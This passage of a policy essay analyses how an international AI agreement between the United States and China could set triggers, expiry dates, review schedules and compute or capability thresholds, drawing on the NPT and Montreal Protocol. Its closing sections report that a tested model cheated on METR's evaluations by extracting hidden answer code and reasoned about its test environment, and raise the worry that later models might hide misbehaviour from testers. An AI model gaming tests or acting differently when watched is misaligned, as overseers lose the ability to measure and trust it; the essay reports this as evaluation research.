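Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months' notice of withdrawal to protect the countries that stay. The departing country would spend the year giving up or disabling its large chip clusters under supervision. Finke is more concerned with protecting the country that leaves, and would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

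### Two further tests for rivals

When the parties are rivals, a drafter should also ask whether one side can set off or block the trigger, and whether the trigger leaves enough time to act. Finke discusses manipulation but includes neither question in his list.

Someone who wanted to keep an agreement's limits on AI could cause AI incidents on purpose. One tracker counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a staged incident might not look unusual. If relaxing the limits required a particular country to join a global AI project, that country could also keep the limits in place by refusing.

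One side can control a trigger even if it is easy to verify, so control should be tested separately. Suppose strict limits start when any company trains a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. Both governments might be able to confirm this, but the leading country could delay the limits by telling its companies to stop at 9.9 × 10^26, or approve a larger run when strict limits would hurt its rival most. Before signing, each side should work out the easiest ways for the other to cause or prevent the trigger.

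*AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to ensure that a trigger leaves enough time, which is to set the threshold for a pause by how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. The approach is modeled on the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the post calls for an estimated margin of two to three years, because the estimate could be badly wrong and governments need at least one year to react. Progress may also be fastest near the end, since better AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

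A tightening trigger is early enough if the time left before serious danger is longer than the time needed to notice that it has fired, declare it and put the limits into effect. Scher and colleagues, for example, give governments 120 days to move large chip clusters into declared facilities. If evaluators needed two months to confirm a test result and governments took two more to accept it, about eight months would pass before the clusters were in those facilities. A trigger that fired six months before the danger would be too late, even if everyone did their job.

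According to the LessWrong post, fully autonomous AI self-improvement is only one or two years away. If so, a margin of two to three years is already gone, so the post favours destroying some of today's most capable models. People who expect slower progress would have more room to set a threshold above current models.

A trigger that loosens limits should also leave members time to respond if it fires by mistake. Raising a cap in small steps, as Finke proposes, gives them a chance to notice a problem and restore the old limit.

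### What vague wording does in each direction

A vague trigger tends to leave the current rules in place, whether it is meant to start new limits or loosen existing ones, because governments usually have to agree before anything changes.

Suppose an unnecessary limit does 1 unit of harm, while having no limit when AI is dangerous does 9. A limit is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 10%. Washington puts that chance at 5% and Beijing at 20%, and their agreement refers only to "unacceptable risk". Washington will refuse to start a limit if there isn't one yet, and Beijing will refuse to lift one that already exists. The outcome therefore depends on whether a limit was already in place, even though the governments' beliefs and the agreement's wording are the same in both cases.

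In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can change the rules only by consensus. The head of the technical body can tighten some limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. So even an urgent tightening could lapse if one government had doubts about it.

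Triggers for tightening controls are often vague. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with strict oversight of training above a compute threshold. According to their summary in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the treaty would let a network of AI safety institutes pause development "if risks are unacceptable". Two institutes could disagree about whether the same test results show unacceptable risk.

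AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which several civil society groups published during the UN General Assembly, asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, "until it can be done safely". The problem is that governments still have to define both the threshold at which the limit would start and the standard of safety that would end it.

This asymmetry affects Finke's ranking of accuracy above verifiability. The ranking makes sense for a loosening trigger, because a dispute leaves the limit in place, which is the safer mistake for governments that fear AI. Those governments should put verifiability first for a tightening trigger, because a dispute would stop the limit from taking effect. They may do better with a crude compute threshold that both sides can check than with a more accurate test they would argue about. Someone who thinks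 the dangers are exaggerated would worry more about a vague loosening trigger, which could deprive people of useful AI for decades.

A loosening trigger can also be too strict rather than too vague. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* says that development should resume when it becomes possible to build "provably safe" AI. But Finke notes that many AI developers treat this as unachievable, and if they are right, the pause would be permanent. Requiring several conditions at once makes release less likely as well. Scher and colleagues suggest four:

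- a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems
- established consensus that methods for aligning ASI work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of AI
- a cautious, globally monitored development project

If each independently had a 70% chance of being in place within 20 years, the chance of having all four by then would be only 24%.

Uncertainty about how a limit would end can also stop governments from accepting it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, records a debate about one such limit. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to prohibiting superintelligence "until proven safe" because he did not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He said he would have stayed silent about a call never to build it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures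 Project, who had assumed the exit condition was a concession to people like Ball.

States may also stop complying. Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), discuss an agreement that requires large chip clusters to contain devices that enforce its rules. The technology could not stop a country that can make its own chips from leaving the devices out. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect members to continuously renegotiate how large a cluster without the devices may be. Members would lower the limit if oversight worked badly or AI proved more dangerous than expected, and raise it if oversight worked well or AI proved less dangerous.

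Using the same evidence to decide when to enter and leave a phase makes it harder to define one condition precisely and leave the other vague. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a similar approach for AI companies. Developers would pause certain work when a model failed a set of safety tests and resume only after reaching stated safety thresholds.

### Applying the tests to the superintelligence statement

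Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a good test case because many people have endorsed its loosening trigger. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, launched it in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement's proposed prohibition on superintelligence would last at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control and "strong public buy-in", the two conditions that Scher and colleagues cite. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeats both, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, sees it as an expression of shared concern rather than a detailed policy, but someone drafting an agreement might well be tempted to copy its wording.

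A trigger that requires scientific consensus and public support does fairly well on accuracy. A consensus among independent scientists would be good evidence that a technology is safe, although they could all be wrong. Public support shows that people accept the technology, but it is little evidence of whether the technology is dangerous.

This trigger would be hard to verify because nobody has specified which scientists count or how many must agree. Polls can measure public opinion, but "strong" could mean 55% or 80%, and "the public" could mean one country or the whole world. The institute's own poll, described in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), covered only the United States. In it, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Finke notes that most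 countries have little polling on limits to AI.

The wording would also preserve little sovereignty, because a government that changed its mind would have to wait for scientists and the public unless the treaty allowed withdrawal. Precedent is weak too. Finke examined the exit terms of eight international agreements and their successors, covering subjects from warships to the climate, and found no specific criteria for ending a whole agreement. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met conditions like these.

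Either government could probably stop the trigger from firing by encouraging its own scientists to disagree. Making it fire would be much harder, because a government would also have to persuade the other side's scientists. There is little risk of acting too late while the prohibition lasts. The danger would come afterward if governments lifted the prohibition all at once, leaving no time to correct a mistake.

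A more precise version might create a panel of 30 scientists, half chosen by each government, to vote once a year on a specific safety question. The compute cap would rise one step if at least 24 voted yes. Since each government would choose only 15 members, a rise would need at least nine yes votes from each side. The result would be easy to verify, and neither government could loosen the cap alone. But any seven members could block a rise, so either government could keep the cap in place by choosing scientists who would never vote yes.

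## Setting dates and review conferences

The panel of scientists in the last example already depends on the calendar, since its members would have to consider the question every year, even if they never voted yes. Other clauses use dates either to impose a limit outright or only to schedule a meeting, and drafters can easily confuse the two.

### Four ways to use a date

A fixed start date is the day a duty takes effect. An expiry date is the day a duty ends unless the parties vote to renew it, as in Finke's five-year term. A review conference is a meeting the parties must hold at set intervals. A deadline for reaching an agreement is the day by which negotiators should finish writing it.

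A drafter can judge the value of such a clause by asking what would happen if the date arrived and the governments could not agree on anything.

| Clause | Example | Result if the governments cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | A cap on training applies from 1 January 2029 | The cap applies |
| Expiry date with a renewal vote | The cap lapses after five years unless members extend it | The cap ends |
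| Review conference | Members meet every three years to reconsider the cap | The old cap stays |
| Deadline for an agreement | Members will agree on a cap by the end of 2028 | There is no cap |

The start date triggers tighter rules and the expiry date triggers looser ones. A review conference starts a new phase only if its participants have the power to change the rules and manage to use it.

### What a date can and cannot do

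A date has the advantage that everyone can tell when it arrives, without inspectors or access to each other's models. Companies also know how long they have to prepare, and neither government can start the next phase early or delay it by controlling the size of a training run.

A distant date may also be easier to accept because neither country can be sure which of them the limit would hurt more. Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and either country could be leading three years from now. This reasoning would not persuade a government that expects to keep its lead, and Trump says he expects the United States to keep its lead.

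The main weakness of a fixed date is that it doesn't depend on what AI can do by then. If the Automated Coder milestone arrives between 2027 and 2030, as the AI Futures Project expects, a cap that began on 1 January 2029 could come two years after it or almost two years before it. Someone who fears AI would consider the cap wasteful if it came that early, and useless if it came that late.

Another problem with expiry dates is that people prepare for them. Finke notes that if AI companies were confident that members would not renew the limits, they could spend the last months preparing for a burst of development. Members might then have to limit these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The renewal vote would also give everyone with an interest in the outcome an occasion to pressure governments.

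The US-China trade truce shows how governments bargain around an expiry date. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension was due to lapse in late November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes that date as a test of China's resolve after Washington tightened its chip controls. Expiry dates are attractive to rivals because either government can let a concession lapse without breaking a promise, but this also makes whatever the concession protects insecure.

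### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: one decision and many reviews

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, provides for both an end-of-term decision and regular reviews, and the two have very different records. Its members accept that only five countries may have nuclear weapons, and those five promise to pursue disarmament. West Germany, Italy and others had resisted making this arrangement permanent, so the drafters set an initial term of 25 years. Article X required a conference at the end of that term, where a majority of members could decide for all of them whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods.

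The conference opened in New York in April 1995. Canada collected the signatures of a majority of members for an indefinite extension, so opponents knew they would lose a vote. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

In return, opponents got a programme for disarmament and a stronger review process as part of the same package. The programme asked negotiators to finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests no later than 1996. They nearly failed when India blocked the text in the Geneva negotiating body, but Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The treaty is still not in force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so.

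The programme also called for negotiations on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. These were to start immediately and finish early, but the programme gave no date for finishing. Serious negotiations have never begun. The comparison suggests that deadlines help, though the test ban had a head start because countries had been negotiating it since 1994. It also shows that a deadline for agreeing on a text is much weaker than a date on which the text takes effect.

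NPT members review the treaty roughly every five years. At the ten conferences from 1975 to 2022, they agreed on a full final document only in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. In 1995, they extended the treaty but could not agree on a review of how they had carried it out. In 2015, the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft because of its terms for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The 2010 review had set 2012 as the date for that conference, but it never took place. The pandemic delayed the 2020 review until August 2022, when Russia blocked the final document over passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine.

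Countries have not always kept to what they agreed at review conferences. In 2000, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed thirteen steps towards disarmament, including preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and Russia. The United States withdrew from that treaty two years later.

The eleventh review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was scheduled for New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Even complete agreement there could not have tightened the treaty, because an amendment needs approval from a majority of all members, including all five recognised nuclear powers, and then ratification by a similar majority, and the members have never passed one.

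### The Montreal Protocol: reviews that tightened the limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best precedent for giving scheduled reviews a larger role. The original text mainly covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998.

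These were fixed start dates, but the last one, for the 50% cut, would apply unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Members who wanted a weaker limit therefore had to build a large coalition, while those content with the schedule did not have to act.

The drafters also planned for new evidence. Article 6 required members to assess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from panels of scientific, technical and economic experts. A separate clause let members adjust the size and timing of the cuts by consensus or, if attempts at consensus failed, by a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption. An adjustment bound every member six months after formal notice, without ratification by national parliaments.

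Members used the clause at the first opportunity. In London in June 1990, they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the phase-out forward to 1996. They adjusted the schedules for various chemicals again in 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2007. They reached these decisions by consensus, though a government that held out would have known the others could outvote it.

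Under the Montreal Protocol, adjustments apply only to chemicals already under control. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI agreement could divide its rules in the same way. Members might be able to lower a compute threshold by adjustment but need an amendment to start restricting research into algorithms.

### Why one kind of review worked

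The most obvious difference is that Montreal's members could change binding numbers at a scheduled meeting, whereas the NPT's reviews could produce only a statement, which any member could block. The NPT's history supports this explanation. In 1995, the members and many of the quarrels were the same, but a majority could decide, and the conference made its decision on time. However, that decision was easier than tightening a limit would have been, because it left everyone's existing duties unchanged.

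The ozone negotiators also had better evidence. In March 1988, a large international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning well beyond Antarctica, and soon afterwards DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. By the time of the London meeting, companies had started to develop substitutes, and a fund created there helped poorer countries pay for the change. The nuclear powers, by contrast, have no substitute for nuclear weapons that they find acceptable.

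These causes are hard to separate, since ministers alarmed by the ozone findings would probably have met in 1990 whatever Article 6 required. The adjustment clause still saved them years of ratification. Tighter AI limits would arguably resemble disarmament more than a change of refrigerant, because a government that accepted them would give up some of the capability itself. If so, copying Montreal's procedure would not produce the same results. But without such a procedure, even governments that agreed on tighter limits would have to negotiate and ratify a new treaty while AI kept improving.

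### The dates now set for AI

The dates now set for AI cooperation only arrange meetings or ask for an agreement, like the last two rows of the table.

The most immediate date is that of the next US-China dialogue, which sources describe differently. The White House announced an exchange "by" November 2026, while the Chinese foreign ministry placed it in November. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, described the commitment as a meeting within the fourth quarter, so a meeting on 10 December would be on time under this version but late under the other two. A drafter should write "no later than 30 November 2026" and specify the time zone if anything important depends on it.

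According to 聯合新聞網, the two governments chose 27 November for the officials' meeting after several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the officials met that day and, if so, what they agreed. The presidents had met separately in Shenzhen eight days earlier. Their meeting led to a general pledge to cooperate more on AI and to the unwritten understanding Bessent described about military decisions.

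Published reports on the agenda give some idea what a useful session would produce. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account run by China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators. They said that the September talks had been short of time and that specific questions would have to wait until November. The article listed three topics. The first was a shared way to grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second was incident reporting: which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. The third was giving China a full part in AI discussions and bringing in more countries.

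A session would give the channel real content if it settled a reporting time and a list of incidents, but it would meet the November commitment even if it only set a date for another session. The date may have hurried the preparations, but whether the governments kept it is a poor measure of progress.

The dialogue's timing also depends on the two countries' trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place under their trade consultation mechanism. Preparations for the second have used the same mechanism. This gives AI officials a regular opportunity to meet, but a dispute over chips or minerals before the truce expires in January could prevent a meeting.

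The Global Call for AI Red Lines set a more ambitious date, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed, with working means of enforcement. Possible red lines included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting AI systems copy themselves without human permission. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, launched the appeal in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly's high-level week.

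With about a month left, governments seem very unlikely to meet that deadline. US-China agreements so far fall far short of it, and the US government opposes the general idea. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Stan reported that Washington asked the G20 not to govern AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

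The human-control understanding overlaps with the red line on nuclear weapons. Supporters could build on it, but they would need a written text, more countries and some way to check compliance. Campaigners could organise around the deadline, but it gave governments no reason to hurry, since none had accepted it and missing it has no consequences for them.

The United Nations has set up something closer to Montreal's cycle of expert reports and meetings. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel reports each year on the evidence about AI's risks and opportunities, but it cannot prescribe policy or cover military uses. Governments discuss the report, but they have no agreed limit to adjust. If they agreed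 on one, the panel's reports could support regular adjustments to it.

### How often a review should happen

Article XIV of MIRI's draft treaty provides for a review every three years. That is more frequent than the NPT's five-year cycle or the Montreal Protocol's four-year cycle, but AI changes far faster than nuclear arsenals or the ozone layer.

Time horizons give a rough measure of the speed of AI progress. In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon at an 80% success rate was doubling every 4.2 months. If time horizons double every four months, they double nine times in the three years between reviews, growing by a factor of 2^9 = 512.

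A model that starts with a time horizon of 16 hours would then reach about 8,200 hours by the first review, or roughly four years of work for one person. Delegates would be judging rules written for systems that could do two days' work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR, the research organisation that developed the time-horizon measure, found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 89 days since 2024.

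| Time between reviews | Growth if horizons double every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 16-fold | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | 256-fold | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years | 4,096-fold | 512-fold | 35-fold |
| 5 years | about 1 million-fold | about 33,000-fold | 380-fold |

These figures extrapolate from a past trend, and the measure behind it is near its upper limit. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can yet confirm whether the trend continues in the range that matters most. The binding limits in MIRI's draft are also meant to slow progress, so the 512-fold figure is a better guide to an agreement that leaves AI development mostly unrestricted, such as one based on notification, than to a successful halt. Even the slowest column, though, shows a 35-fold change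 in three years.

A drafter can also base the time between decisions on how much growth members will accept in that time. If the doubling time is D months and members will accept F-fold growth, decisions can be at most D × log₂(F) months apart. With a four-month doubling time, that is 4 months for two-fold growth, 12 for eight-fold and 24 for 64-fold.

The review takes up part of this time. Suppose experts need two months to prepare a report, and members then need four months to agree on a new limit and put it into effect. If members will accept eight-fold growth, they have 12 months, so reviews have to start every six months. If they will accept only two-fold growth, they have four months, so no schedule of reviews would be fast enough. They would have to shorten the process or set the limit with a larger margin from the start.

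Meeting every six months is plausible. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 by late November, and their officials planned the second session of the AI dialogue for about two months after the first. Giving such frequent meetings the power to change a limit would be harder.

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues allow members to change the compute thresholds at any time after the agreement takes effect, without waiting for the three-yearly review. This would matter because a fixed threshold allows more capable models as algorithms and data improve. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models close to the frontier in 2025, used about four and five times their cap of 10^24 FLOP, respectively.

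If the computation needed to match a given model halves every year, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 within the cap after two years, and gpt-oss-120B after about two years and four months. Both dates fall before the first three-yearly review. The draft's restrictions on algorithmic research should delay this if inspectors can enforce them.

As Montreal's original schedule suggests, members could partly solve this by writing the expected changes into the agreement with fixed dates. Under the same assumption, they could schedule the cap to halve every year, from 10^24 FLOP to 1.25 × 10^23 after three years, unless both the United States and China voted to skip a step. If a meeting deadlocked, the cap would still halve, which would keep it roughly as strict in practice as when members signed the agreement.

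Reviews would still have to correct the forecast. If the necessary computation halved every eight months, a fixed cap would be about 23 times too loose after three years, while the scheduled cap would be less than three times too loose. Governments that doubt the danger would object that the schedule could tighten the limit too quickly if progress slowed, and that either rival could veto loosening it. They might accept a smaller yearly cut, with larger cuts only after tests showed that models trained under the cap were becoming more capable.

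## Setting a capability threshold

A rule that cuts a training cap further whenever models improve on tests already relies on a capability threshold. To write one, a drafter has to decide which capability is dangerous, how to measure it, what level to set as the threshold, who does the testing and what happens when a model reaches it. Most published proposals settle only some of these questions.

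### Five decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its own models, includes a useful checklist for choosing the capability. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, if tests can measure it, and if people could not have caused the same harm with older tools. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three capabilities that qualify are helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research.

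For rivals to agree on a capability threshold, both governments must also prefer that nobody has the capability. An AI model that helps amateurs make biological weapons threatens both countries and gives neither an advantage. A threshold for cyberattack skills is harder to agree on because both governments have uses for them. Automated AI research is probably the hardest case because it could decide which country leads.

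The choice of measure affects how early a trigger fires. OpenAI's leading indicator for its highest level of AI self-improvement is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Its lagging indicator is a model improvement of the usual size arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. Four months at that pace would bring as much progress as 20 months at the 2024 pace, so a treaty trigger that used only the lagging indicator would fire very late.

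In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a primer that ranks possible tests of an AI model's weapons advice from the most informative to the most practical. Ideally, testers would ask novices to produce a weapon, some with the model and some without, and compare the results, but nobody could safely run that experiment. Testers could use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty instead, but these are slow and expensive. Most testers have used quick question-and-answer tests that are easier than the real task.

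A model that fails an easy capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, as Luca Righetti argues in an essay that *International Agreements on AI Safety* discusses. Passing should therefore lead to a harder test rather than straight to a pause. Righetti suggests starting from a result that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial, and working backwards to a test that somebody can run. This is good advice for a treaty, because the result has to convince two governments that distrust each other.

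The threshold has to be low enough to leave governments time to act. Suppose they think AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of one month, or about 167 working hours, and they need eight months to respond, as in the earlier example. If time horizons double every four months, they quadruple in eight, so the threshold can be no higher than about 42 hours. It would have to be lower still to allow for measurement error.

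Developers know their models best and may get better performance out of them than outsiders can, but they also have a commercial reason not to find anything alarming. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes private auditors running routine tests with the same access as any customer, while government testers with security clearances test for serious risks and get access to the model's internal workings.

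*Coordinated Pausing* has one of the more detailed lists of consequences. A developer whose model failed would stop training it, delay its release, restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research. The proposal does not define "similar." A treaty would have to, because the definition determines which models a rival must pause too.

### From company promises to a treaty

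When Alaga and Schuett wrote *Coordinated Pausing* in 2023, a few developers had started testing for dangerous abilities, but nobody had settled what developers should do if they found any. Under their proposal, a company whose model failed such a test would pause, and the other leading developers would hear about the result and stop work on similar models too.

The scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, hire the same auditor to test all their models, or pause because the law required it. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to cooperation among companies, because competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel.

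Alaga and Schuett did not say how dangerous a model must be to fail. They wanted the threshold to be high, because pausing is very disruptive, but low enough to catch a truly dangerous model. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that AI companies should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The experts could agree with this without agreeing on how dangerous is "sufficiently dangerous".

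The Carnegie Endowment's primer describes a more flexible idea, the *if-then commitment*. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, then the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and delays release or further development only if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to ensure that users could not get that help and terrorists could not steal the model.

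A capability threshold that triggers safeguards can appeal to people who disagree about whether or when AI will reach it. Those who expect the capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive expect to have to do little more than testing. A threshold could help the United States and China for the same reason, since they would not have to agree on how fast AI will improve. They would still have to agree on what counts as the capability and which safeguards are good enough. By mid-2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed commitments based on such thresholds, and sixteen companies had announced plans for them.

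The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, turned the idea into a proposal for governments. It first described a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME magazine in 2024 and worked out the provisions in *International Agreements on AI Safety* the next year:

- Training above a compute threshold comes under oversight. AI safety institutes set the threshold, revise it and may add other measures.
- The institutes or other public bodies test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings.
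- If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the member states make sure that its development stops.
- Accredited auditors check each developer's security and risk management.
- Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computing power they use.
- Governments track chip sales, watch for large data centres and carry out inspections.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would make no exception for an international research laboratory. The United States and China would both have to join. When the paper came out, China had no official AI safety institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that collectively did similar work. A drafter would have to name the body that tests models for each country.

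Under the provisions, the institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the states have to stop its development only if the institutes "determine" that it does. Testers may well be unable to reach either conclusion, in which case the states would not have to stop development. Britain's institute acknowledged in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

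An agreement could let development continue unless someone demonstrates danger, or stop it unless someone demonstrates safety. Governments that fear AI should prefer the second rule. Applied strictly, though, that rule could halt all training above the compute threshold, because nobody yet knows how to demonstrate that a very capable model is safe.

### Counting computation

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can apply before a model exists. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before starting it, but capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. Scher and colleagues consider this decisive because, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

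It is hard to choose a compute threshold. The earlier proposals for international agreements reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would start regulating training at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range that reflects how little anyone knows about how much computation makes a model dangerous.

Scher and colleagues set a second threshold of 10^22 FLOP below their cap of 10^24 FLOP. Developers may train below the lower threshold without permission, but need approval and monitoring between the two. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement begins. The draft treats any unauthorised development over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses.

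These limits allow more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year, which is faster than the yearly halving in the schedule discussed earlier. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP (3^3 × 10^24) today. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the same run would match one of about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP today.

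| Years after signing | A 10^24 run matches this run today, at threefold improvement | At sixfold | Cap that would keep capability constant, at threefold | At sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

At the sixfold rate, the prohibited level would have to fall below 10^22 FLOP within three years. By then, training runs that needed no permission at signing would be dangerous enough to ban.

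The drift also makes cheating easier. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At half its peak speed, a cluster of that size would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, which is too slow to be much of a threat. After three years of threefold annual improvement, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about 54 days.

The draft's restrictions on algorithmic research could slow this drift but may not prevent sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold on its own, equal to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate. A schedule of yearly cuts cannot account for a discovery like that in advance.

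Compute thresholds are best justified as a way to choose which models to examine. *International Agreements on AI Safety* calls them an "initial filter". If a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer loses some time. The filter's main weakness is that it misses small models that are unexpectedly dangerous.

### Testing the model itself

A direct test measures what governments care about, but the result depends on the testers' choices. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and published three very different estimates of its time horizon at a 50% success rate.

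The estimates differ because the model often cheated. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

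Suppose a treaty imposed limits at a time horizon of one month, or about 167 working hours. The model would be far below the threshold, less than halfway to it, or well past it, depending only on how testers scored the cheating. If time horizons double every four months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress.

Counting cheating as success exaggerates a model's ability, because a model that copies an answer has not shown that it could do weeks of honest work. But counting it as plain failure leaves out the model's skill at getting hold of hidden files, which is itself worrying. Failure seems the better score for a threshold about useful research work. For a threshold about cyberattacks, testers should probably record cheating as evidence of danger.

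Even with the scoring settled, METR's 11.3-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range that amounts to another year of progress. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That judgement is sensible, but a rival government could easily refuse to accept it.

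What a model can do also depends on the instructions and software around it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that changing a test's prompts can significantly change a model's score. The Carnegie Endowment's primer warns that a model that seems harmless in testing might show a dangerous ability once someone gives it more tools or trains it differently.

A danger threshold should use the highest score that testers can get from a model, since an attacker would choose the best software available. Giving every model the same prompts and tools is fairer when the aim is to compare companies. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tests a model with the best tools it can find and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do. A treaty that used the highest score would have to let any qualified tester submit a higher one, and scores would tend to rise after a model's release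 as people found better ways to use it.

Tests also become outdated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A treaty that named a particular test could be obsolete before it took effect. Drafters could instead name the capability and give testers authority to replace the tests, provided that both sides approve each new version before anyone sees the results.

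The most troubling problem is that models can recognise when someone is testing them. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This does not mean it held back. It misbehaved quite openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because testers could see it. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection.

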